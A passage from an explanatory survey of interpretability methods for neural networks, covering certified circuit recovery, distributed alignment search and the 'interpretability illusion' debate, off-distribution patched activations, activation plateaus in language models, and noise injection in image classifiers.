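If the gap between the names is 3.5 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 2.8 after patching, recovery is 0.8. Recovery values below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1.

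The simplest confidence sequence allows for the worst possible variation in the scores. After 2,000 tests, its margin is 0.070 on either side, compared with 0.030 for an interval of the same type that permits only one look at the results. Asiaee's better version works like a series of bets. To test whether the true average could be 0.90, it tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the scores will be higher, at odds that would be fair if 0.90 were right. If 0.90 is right, the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the researcher can reject 0.90 if it does.

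If every score were 0.972, the highest stake that Asiaee allows would multiply the capital by 1.036 on each test, and the capital would pass 20 after 85 tests. In the experiment, 13 heads from the name circuit had an average recovery of 0.972. The method certified recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 tests, while the simpler sequence needed 1,875.

The method also stays valid if the researcher chooses later interventions based on earlier results. An intervention tested twice as often as planned gets half the weight, so the average still estimates the result under the original plan. To keep any weight from becoming too large, a fixed share of the tests must follow that plan. Adaptive testing doesn't always reduce the number of tests, however. Certifying one compressed image classifier took 131 tests with adaptive testing and 64 without. Asiaee found adaptive testing more useful for discovering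 failures than for certifying explanations that already work well.

The plan matters because different test settings can support different claims. In the same classifier, the compressed network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, but only 69% of the time when that chance was 50%. A researcher who tests many components and reports the best one also needs a stricter significance threshold, such as 5% divided by 144 when testing all 144 heads.

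Asiaee says that the method certifies an average and doesn't show that the proposed mechanism is right. In the name circuit, for example, the three name movers alone had a recovery of 0.964, nearly as high as all 13 heads, and the method certified 0.90 after 110 tests. The other heads still matter, because the outputs copied from the clean run already contain the right name, and the name movers could select it in that run only because earlier heads had detected that John was repeated.

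## Patching part of an activation, and states the network never reaches on its own

The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small send the name mover heads both the position and the identity of the repeated name. Copying in a head's whole output from another run replaces both signals at once. To locate the position signal, a researcher has to patch only part of the vector, and that part may not correspond to individual neurons.

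Suppose a layer of two units stores two values, *s* and *t*, as *h*1 = *s* + *t* and *h*2 = *s* − *t*. Copying *h*1 alone from another run changes both values. Copying the sum *h*1 + *h*2, which equals 2*s*, while keeping the difference *h*1 − *h*2 fixed changes only *s*. For example, suppose the layer is at (2, −2), so *s* = 0 and *t* = 2, and the other run has (1, 1), so *s* = 1 and *t* = 0. Copying the other run's sum gives (3, −1), so *s* is now 1 and *t* is still 2.

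### Learning what to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find such combinations. The researcher proposes an algorithm, picks one of its variables and chooses how many dimensions the variable may occupy. The method then learns an invertible matrix *W* that expresses the activation in new coordinates, some of them reserved for the variable. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the swap as

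*ĥ* = *W*⁻¹·((*I* − *D*)·*W*·*h*target + *D*·*W*·*h*source)

The matrix *D* has a 1 on its diagonal for each reserved coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The formula converts both activations to the new coordinates, takes the reserved ones from the source run and the rest from the target run, and converts the result back. The network then continues from *ĥ*.

The proposed algorithm determines the right output after each swap. Gradient descent adjusts *W* so that the network gives that output as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy on held-out swaps. Geiger and colleagues extended their theory of causal abstraction to cover variables spread over many neurons.

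If the variable gets one coordinate and *W* is a rotation, the swap reduces to

*ĥ* = *h*target + (*p*source − *p*target)·*v*

where *v* is a vector of length 1 and each *p* is how far that run's activation extends along *v*.

### A patch that works through an unused route

A direction can pass this test even if the network never uses it, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 and carries the information of interest, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output but is 0 on every real input. Patching from (−1, 0) into (1, 0) along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2, replaces a projection of 1/√2 with −1/√2. This is a change of −√2, so the patched activation is (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1). The second coordinate is now −1, which changes the output.

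Patching the first coordinate alone changes something that later layers ignore, and patching the second alone replaces 0 with 0. Patching both gives (−1, 0), which also leaves the output as it was. Patching along the diagonal changes the output because it turns a difference in the first coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected, into a shift of the second, which they call dormant. The size of the shift is proportional to cos α·sin α, where α is the angle between *v* and the disconnected direction, so it is largest at 45 degrees. Training that rewards an effect on the output will therefore favour an even mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions.

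Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in feedforward layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the name task. The layer has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix converts their activations into 768 numbers for the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on the rest of the network.

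They used DAS to find two directions for whether the repeated name comes first or second, one among the layer's neurons and one in the residual stream just after the layer. They then patched each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, which should make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much of the gap between the two names' scores each patch removed on average. Above 100%, the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

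| What they patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only its part that later computation reads | 14% | 128% |
| Only its ignored part | 0% | 14% |

Among the neurons, the learned direction removes nearly half the gap, although replacing all the neurons slightly widens it. Most of the effect disappears without the ignored part, which does nothing by itself. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the 0.71 each that an even mixture would give. In the residual stream, by contrast, the learned direction keeps most of its effect when the ignored part is gone. (No direction there is ignored by every later layer, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as ignored if the three name movers do not read it.)

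Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in most feedforward layers between two communicating components. Such a layer reads the residual stream, so its neurons vary with any signal that passes through, and some combination of neurons can write to almost any direction in the stream. The layer's learned weights hardly matter for this. When the researchers replaced them with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

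The same mechanism may explain why a language model's facts can be edited in layers that do not seem to store them, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. The editing method, ROME, makes a small change to one feedforward layer's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer, such as Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model studied above, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction. These interventions almost completely failed when the researchers removed the ignored part of the direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a fact, though this is not a fault in ROME, since an edit may work by creating a new pathway.

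### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called such results an interpretability illusion. Researchers who had developed DAS rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They think the directions reflect how a network spreads information over its units. Ordinary inputs nearly always cause some variation in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well contain a part that those layers ignore.

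They illustrated this with a small network from the original paper. It takes a number *x*, sets three hidden units to (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs 2·*h*2 + *h*3, which is *x*. If *x* is 1 and we patch *h*3 from a run where *x* is 5, the output is 5. Patching along the diagonal of *h*1 and *h*2 instead gives hidden units of (3, 2, 1), which also output 5. Makelov and colleagues regard *h*3 as the faithful direction and the diagonal as the illusory one. But the direction of *h*3, (0, 0, 1), also has a part that the output ignores. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder gives an output of only 1.8. The faithful direction therefore seems to fail the test for illusions.

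The 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at a length of 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and *h*3 passes. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their case, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. Their broader point still holds, because the diagonal also passes after rescaling. The output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer, so removing everything that doesn't affect it always leaves that same direction. The test therefore can't separate faithful from illusory directions in this network. It is less constrained in layer 8 of GPT-2, where the output depends on up to 768 dimensions.

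Makelov and colleagues also concede that the small network's labels are artificial. If we rotate its axes, the diagonal becomes a unit that carries *x* to the output, and the other two axes become a disconnected unit and a dormant one. We can change coordinates in a similar way in the two-coordinate example. Let *a* be the sum of the coordinates and *b* their difference. The output depends on the second coordinate, (*a* − *b*)/2, so we could describe the layer as using two signals that cancel on every real input. The diagonal patch then changes *a* but not *b*.

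These are two descriptions of one function, so we can't decide between them by intervening on the layer. The choice depends on which units we count as meaningful. For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues argue the cancelling description is less plausible because it would require strong signals to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer, and because the effect appears even with random weights. They also think the boundary between attention heads and feedforward layers is more than a choice of coordinates, since the two tend to have different roles.

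Wu and colleagues also object that the learned direction in layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the position signal, so one that removes half the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues correctly note that halving a tiny gap could have no visible effect, but the average gap here was about 3.3, so halving it is a large change.

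Their criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained this way only has to match the trivial algorithm "return the source run's answer", and it probably won't work for other facts. The name experiments don't have this weakness, because the test prompts used new names and a new sentence template.

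Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiments and got nearly the same results, with scores of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the layer's neurons. They also found that no single attention head in layer 8 scored above 0%. The two most important heads together scored less than 20%, so the position signal seems to be spread over many heads.

The dispute is therefore mostly about what we can conclude from a successful patch. The patch shows that moving the activation along the learned direction changes the output, but the first row of the table conflicts with the further claim that layer 8 passes on the position signal in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream and checking how a direction produces its effect.

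### How common off-distribution states are

The patched activation (0, −1) is an off-distribution state, an activation vector unlike any the network produces on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues showed that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius *r*, with the source activation at (*r*, 0) and the target at (0, *r*), measured from the centre. Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the target gives (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

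Some swaps stay inside the disc, but a thorough experiment will eventually include one that leaves it. Grant and colleagues prove that boxes with sides parallel to the axes are the only convex shapes for which every swap stays inside.

Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on versions of Llama with seven or eight billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with a reconstruction from a limited number of learned features. The third method is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. The researchers compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, which is how far the points in one set must move, on average, to form the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural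 activations. They caution that this does not make conclusions drawn from these methods wrong.

Moving an activation outside its natural range is harmless to many claims if the change doesn't affect later computation. If a weight matrix *M* sends a change *δ* to zero, then *M*(*h* + *δ*) = *M*·*h*, and the next layer receives the same input as it would have without the change. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, a patch that replaces 0.2 with 3 doesn't change the network's behaviour.

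Other departures activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs. Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. Only an off-distribution state could distinguish networks A and B, but the same state would be poor evidence of what either network does on real inputs.

### A hidden pathway

One of Grant and colleagues' synthetic networks shows how mean-difference patching can give the expected answer by an unexpected route. Four numbers, (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*), feed three units, each of which outputs zero when its total is negative:

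unit 1 = max(0, 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, *b* − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, *a* + *b* − *c* − *d*)

The network adds the three outputs and chooses class A if the sum is positive. Each class has two possible activations. The average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the patch adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
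|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, but the first does so through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations. A researcher who looked only at the output would count both patches as successes.

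Grant and colleagues report that the effect disappears when they move the patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations, and they take this as confirmation that the departure from the natural range caused the effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the nearest point is the class A average, which has a score of 0. The same correction would also cancel the second patch, which works through a unit that class A does use.

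A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. An extended version of the network has a third class, C, whose score rises with a separate context value. After the first patch, the network chooses A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. With a natural class A activation, it chooses C only when the value exceeds 1.25. Tests with context values below 0.75 would therefore miss the change, and nobody can test every context in a large model.

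### Keeping patched activations close to natural ones

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce these departures by adding a term to the training of DAS. For each swap, they collect natural activations in which the algorithm's variables have the values that the patched activation should represent. Their average, *c*, serves as a target, and the added loss is

½·|*ĥ* − *c*|² − ½·cos(*ĥ*, *c*)

where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors' directions agree. In the seven-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy.

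Grant and colleagues also tested a modified version of the loss that applies only to the dimensions assigned to variables. The data had ten classes arranged on a grid of two informative dimensions, plus 16 dimensions of noise. DAS trained with the new loss alone had an earth mover's distance of 0.007 along the informative dimensions, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Both had an accuracy above 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the new loss, because they kept the alignment with the lowest distance for the new loss but the one with the highest accuracy for ordinary DAS.

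The new loss also helped when they learned an alignment on closely spaced classes and tested it on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, smaller distances went with better transfer, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. But the runs used different training objectives, so the smaller distance may not be what improved transfer.

The method penalises harmless and harmful departures alike, and a smaller distance does not guarantee that every hidden pathway stays inactive. Grant and colleagues tested the modified version only on simple synthetic data, and they have no general way to tell which departures would undermine a given claim. Because the target is an average, it may also be unnatural. In the three-unit network, a patch that exactly reached the class A average would not make the network choose A.

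### Alignments that can fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require *W* to be linear, although DAS normally does. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then under fairly weak assumptions it can align any network perfectly with any algorithm. When any such map is allowed, perfect agreement under interventions is therefore not evidence of how the network works.

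One assumption, input-injectivity, is that different inputs always produce different activations in a hidden layer, so the activation determines which input the network received. Another, output-surjectivity, is that for every possible output, some activation of the layer produces it. The definition of abstraction also requires the algorithm and the network to give the same outputs when nobody intervenes.

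The earlier algorithm for XOR, which computes *P* = OR and *Q* = NAND and outputs *P* AND *Q*, illustrates why a flexible map is so powerful, though it is not their proof. In any network that computes XOR and has a hidden layer that meets both assumptions, each of the four inputs has its own activation in that layer. The map can therefore assign each activation the right values of *P* and *Q* and use a leftover coordinate to separate (0, 1) from (1, 0).

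Suppose we take *P* from the input (0, 0) and *Q* from (1, 1). Both are 0, a combination that no single input produces, and the algorithm outputs 0. To pass the test, the map only has to convert this combination into some activation for which the network outputs 0. It can match the algorithm's output for every other combination in the same way, whether or not the network computes OR or NAND. A linear map has much less freedom, because fixing where it sends a few activations determines where it sends the rest.

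In experiments that went further than the theorem, Sutter and colleagues used small networks trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match in being equal or unequal. Earlier researchers using linear maps had found the first layer easier to align with the proposed algorithms than later layers, but this difference disappeared with more flexible maps. Flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy in untrained networks with random weights. On the name task, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy in untrained language models from the Pythia family, and they also aligned the name algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

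A powerful enough map can perform the computation itself, just as a powerful enough probe can memorise random labels. An accuracy score therefore means little unless it is well above what the same type of map achieves on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps could achieve a perfect score as training progressed, so a map's complexity seems to carry information about the model. But they see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

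One response is to keep the linear restriction as an assumption about how networks store information. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do, and a search limited to linear maps would not easily find such a variable in a language model. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, though the networks may not use those concepts as variables in their computations.

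*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that even exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. To locate the variables, a researcher also needs a map that assigns each one a separate part of the network.

The linear restriction rules out arbitrary lookup tables, but it still allows the diagonal patch. *Parasite Features* (2026) demonstrates this with a language model that has an extra neuron with no effect on its output. Patching along a direction at 45 degrees between that neuron and the direction for grammatical number can make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural, which it should not do in English. Replacing the model's entire activation with one from a sentence that differs only in the subject's gender would expose the mistake, because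 the verb should stay the same.

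## Pushing language-model activations in chosen directions

Copying an activation from another run shows how a network responds to one new state. Researchers can instead push the activation gradually and plot a curve of the responses, which shows how far they can push before the output changes.

### Stable regions

In 2024, several groups found that the output often changes in a sudden step. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". For each pair, they recorded the residual stream vectors, *A* and *B*, at the last word just after the first layer. They replaced *A* with *A* + *t*·(*B* − *A*), raised *t* from 0 to 1 and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved.

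When the prompts needed different continuations, the output barely changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle and then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues called the flat parts stable regions. When the prompts were similar, as with "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight, which they took as a sign that both prompts lie in the same region. This inference is weaker because they divided each curve by its own final value. A straight line therefore shows that the output changed evenly, but the total change could still have been large.

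Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models, up to seven billion parameters, and grew sharper during training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already found such plateaus in GPT-2 Small. When they turned an activation from real text in a random direction, the model's predictions hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Random vectors used in place of real activations had no such plateau.

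The plateaus seem to come from the feedforward layers. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) interpolated between prompts in GPT-2 Large while holding some components at their average output. Freezing the feedforward layers removed the plateaus, but freezing the attention layers had little effect. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter, so no single layer was responsible.

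### Turning an activation at constant length

To compare directions fairly, researchers turn the activation towards each one without changing its length. Write *a* for the activation and |*a*| for its length. They remove the part of the chosen direction that lies along *a*, rescale the rest to a vector *u* of length 1, and compute

*a*(α) = cos α·*a* + sin α·|*a*|·*u*

For example, if *a* is (10, 0) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), then *u* is (0, 1), and turning *a* by 30 degrees gives (8.7, 5), which still has length 10. The researcher runs the rest of the network from *a*(α), measures how far a later activation moves, and records the breaking angle, which is the angle at which this distance passes a threshold.

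Simply adding a vector to an activation can change both its direction and its length, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate. If *a* = (10, 0), adding 5 units along (0.6, 0.8) gives (13, 4), which is longer than *a* and turned by 17 degrees. Adding 5 units along (−0.6, 0.8) gives (7, 4), which is shorter than *a* and turned by 30 degrees. The second push could have the larger effect just because it removes some of the original activation. Length also matters because whatever later layers add to a very long residual-stream vector is small by comparison.

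Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found this problem in Heimersheim and Mendel's work. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported that pushing one real activation towards another had more effect than pushing it towards a random vector. They had computed their directions by subtracting the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim showed that such directions have unusually large effects. Heimersheim later added a note that he was less confident in the result. In the formula above, subtracting *a* from a direction makes no difference, because the procedure removes any component along *a*.

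A breaking angle means little by itself, since a large enough turn in almost any direction will change the output. Researchers therefore need random directions as controls, and the comparison depends on how they draw them. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions but vary along only one axis, and only that axis affects later layers. A random direction typically has about a tenth of its length along that axis, so it will seem weak compared with almost any direction computed from real activations. A fairer control draws random directions with the same covariance as real activations.

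### Pure directions and mixtures

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. This is called superposition. Each active feature then produces small false signals along many others. Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network computing with such features needs error correction that suppresses the false signals and keeps the real ones.

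Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested a consequence of this theory in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. If the network suppresses small signals along each feature, a push along one feature should break the plateau sooner than an equally large push split between two features.

Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. They rotated the residual stream at layer 2, at the last position of 30 short web texts, and measured how far it moved at layer 40, the second-to-last layer. For each pair of directions, they found the largest median response along each and set the threshold at half the smaller value. If these responses were 300 and 280, the threshold would be 140. They had first tried one threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it while others passed it almost at once.

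They then turned the activations towards mixtures of the two directions. Let φ be the mixing angle, which is 0 for the first direction alone and 90 degrees for the second alone. If the two directions break the plateau at α₁ and α₂, the breaking angle α of a mixture should satisfy

(sin α·cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α·sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

They wanted to find the exponent *p*. When *p* is 2, splitting a push between the directions makes no difference once each has been scaled by its own breaking angle. When *p* is above 2, a mixed push must be larger to break the plateau. For example, if each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, an even mixture breaks it at 30 degrees when *p* is 2, at 34 degrees when *p* is 3, and at 45 degrees when *p* is infinite. An infinite *p* would mean that each direction has its own independent threshold.

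They tried six kinds of direction. Three were candidate features and three were controls.

| Kind of direction | How they obtained it | Mean *p* (95% interval) | Median *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The 33 most active learned features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | Search for the largest downstream effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
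| Principal component | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random difference | Average difference between unmatched texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Random | Every direction equally likely | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The candidate features have exponents above 2, while the controls stay close to 2. The random differences are the strictest control because they inherit the covariance of real activations and differ from the contrastive directions mainly in lacking a shared concept.

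The effect is small, however. With *p* at 2.3, an even mixture of two directions that each break at 30 degrees would break at 31.5 degrees. The exponent also doesn't measure how sensitive each direction is. If one direction breaks at 20 degrees and the other at 40, an even mixture with the same *p* would break at about 26 degrees, so it would still be much more sensitive than the direction that breaks at 40.

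The contrastive result also appeared in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya Expanse and Yi 1.5. It held with perturbations at layers 5, 10 and 20, other measurement layers, halved or doubled thresholds, and additive pushes instead of rotations. Across all these variations, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

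Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also checked the method on a small artificial network whose features they knew, with 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. The true features had exponents between 3 and 3.4, random directions had exponents near 2, and directions that roughly matched the true features (a cosine of about 0.8) had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6. They therefore think the exponents in language models are probably lower bounds, because their candidate directions are unlikely to match the true features exactly. That is plausible, but the artificial network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, and they place little weight on its exact values.

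### What each kind of direction assumes

Researchers who use a contrastive direction assume that the prompts differ in only one respect and that a single direction represents the difference. One pair of prompts for gender, "He ran home" and "She ran home", differs only in the pronoun. The prompts for Python were English sentences and equivalent code, which also differ in punctuation, layout and vocabulary, so the resulting direction may well combine many features. At layer 2, where the model has done little processing, a direction labelled "honesty" may also reflect the particular words in the prompts.

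Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few features from a long list. Their ordinary training doesn't test whether the language model's later layers use those features. A learned feature may therefore have no role in the model's computation, as may a property that a probe recovers.

MELBO, which Mack and Turner introduced in 2024, does not need labelled prompts or a list of features. It adjusts a direction until pushing activations along it changes a later layer's activations as much as possible. Treating the resulting direction as a feature assumes that strong effects indicate features, which is the assumption being tested.

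### From sensitivity to features

MELBO directions will be sensitive because the method selects for sensitivity. The exponent partly avoids this circularity by comparing each mixture's breaking angle with those of the two directions it combines. But if both directions are peaks of sensitivity, turning slightly away from either one weakens the effect. Mixtures close to each peak must then break at a larger angle than the peak itself, which tends to raise the exponent whether or not the peaks are features.

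The MELBO result could still tell us something about the network, because an exponent above 2 suggests that the response has several peaks. At *p* = 2, only the stronger of two directions can be a peak, since turning the weaker one towards it always increases the weaker one's effect. The exponent doesn't show what the peaks represent, though. The contrastive and autoencoder results are better evidence because nobody chose those directions for their effect on later layers.

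A more direct test is to search for directions with high exponents and see what they do. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments and report that the directions they found did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient. Even its necessity is hard to confirm, since nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

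An exponent above 2 doesn't require error correction. In a purely linear network, two directions at right angles can have effects that partly cancel in later layers, so a mixture of them needs a larger push. If the two effects are equally strong, a cosine of just −0.09 between them makes an equal mixture break about as late as an exponent of 2.3 would. But a cosine of +0.09 would similarly lower the exponent, so cancellation could explain the median over 318 contrastive pairs only if it were more common than reinforcement. The random differences show no such tendency. Reversing one direction in each pair would test this explanation, because effects that cancelled would then reinforce each other.

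The statistics of natural activations can also make a direction look important. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and measured the change in its predictions over about two million tokens. One direction they used was the difference between two other real activations, which should be a combination of features if activations are sums of features. It had a larger effect than a fully random direction, but almost the same effect as the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations.

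Autoencoder feature directions also had larger effects than fully random directions, but their effects were larger or smaller than those of the covariance-matched control depending on the autoencoder. Autoencoders that used fewer features at a time had more influential directions. Of the three types of autoencoder compared, the one trained to preserve the model's predictions had the least influential directions. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the size of an effect measured how much the model relies on a feature. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that this type's directions may be closer to fully random ones.

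The plateaus have other possible explanations. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that any accurate model should have them, with or without superposition, because slightly different texts often need the same prediction. Heimersheim replied that this doesn't explain how the model achieves it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider the possibility that natural activations lie on a curved surface and that later layers pull nearby activations back to it. This wouldn't require features that keep the same direction everywhere. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) report that layers partly correct the output of the layer before them in five of seven model families. They suggest that layers output several candidate features and that the next layer removes some of them.

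### Activations built from features

If a model builds its activations from autoencoder features, a vector assembled from those features should behave like a natural activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tested this in an early layer of GPT-2 Small (*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, 2024). In their most careful version of the test, they replaced every active feature of a real activation with another that matched it in strength and in its angle to the strongest feature.

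They first pushed real activations towards different targets in steps of equal length. On average, the output changed fastest after 41 steps when the target was another real activation, 43 when it was an assembled one and 52 when it was a random vector with matching mean and covariance. The assembled activations therefore seemed almost like real ones.

This success came partly from the assembled targets being closer to the starting points than some of the alternatives were. When Giglemiani and colleagues measured each step as a fraction of the way to the target, the careful version lost its advantage. Its results differed from those for real targets by 0.22, compared with 0.19 for features picked at random, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

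They then pushed the assembled activations in random directions. Real activations had clear plateaus around them, but the plateaus around the assembled ones were no flatter than those around random vectors. Errors in the autoencoder's reconstructions explained little of the difference. The plateaus must therefore depend on something besides the features' strengths and their angles to the strongest feature, such as which features tend to occur together.

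In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in three newer models with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared natural activations with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance. Natural activations usually grew longer as they passed through a layer, while the random vectors often shrank. At the best layer in each model, a natural activation grew more than a random vector between 96.5% and 99.7% of the time, though the rate was much lower at some other layers. The difference faded as the random vectors passed through more layers, which is what error correction would produce.

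Finlayson and colleagues also rotated one natural activation towards another while keeping its length constant. Later layers stretched the space between the two, so that each lay in its own region of low sensitivity, which the researchers call a basin. Pairs of random vectors usually shared one basin. Matching the covariance therefore makes random vectors a fairer control, but they still differ from natural activations.

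These boundaries help predict what a push will do. In Llama 3.1, Finlayson and colleagues pushed activations from English text along the average difference between English and Chinese activations, to make the model continue in Chinese. They adjusted each push so that the activation landed at the least sensitive point of the neighbouring basin. On web text not used for tuning, the model's top choice was a clearly non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. Choosing the ideal strength for each token would have given 3.9%.

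The gain is modest, but it comes from an intervention and not just from mapping the boundaries. It supports treating a basin as a state the model can be in, such as writing Chinese. Such a state probably involves many features, so finding its boundary along one direction doesn't show that the direction represents a single feature.

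## Adding random noise inside image classifiers

Random noise pushes an activation in every direction at once, so a researcher doesn't have to choose a direction first. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) used it to study image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "horse" and "airplane".

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Ren and colleagues left the image and the weights alone and added noise after every activation function:

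*a*new = max(0, *W*·*a* + *b*) + σ·ξ

Here *a* is the previous layer's activation, *W* holds the weights, and *b* holds the biases, which are constants the layer adds to its totals. The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector ξ contains a fresh random number for each unit, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Ren and colleagues ran each image 1,000 times (100 times for ImageNet, a much larger dataset) and counted how often each class won. If "horse" wins 870 of the 1,000 runs, its estimated probability at that σ is 0.87.

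When σ is small, this tally depends on the image. When σ is large, every image gives the same tally.

### Why the image stops mattering

Ren and colleagues prove that each noisy activation is the sum of σ·*v* and *r*. The vector *v* depends only on the weights and the noise. The remainder *r* contains all the information about the image, and its maximum size does not depend on σ.

In the first layer, *v* is simply ξ, and *r* is the ordinary activation. The second layer multiplies their sum by its weights and adds its biases, which gives σ·*W*·*v* + (*W*·*r* + *b*). Two properties of ReLU then keep the parts separate. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and changing its input by some amount changes its output by no more than that amount. ReLU therefore produces σ·max(0, *W*·*v*) plus a correction no longer than *W*·*r* + *b*. After the layer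 adds its own noise, the new parts satisfy

*v*new = max(0, *W*·*v*) + ξ

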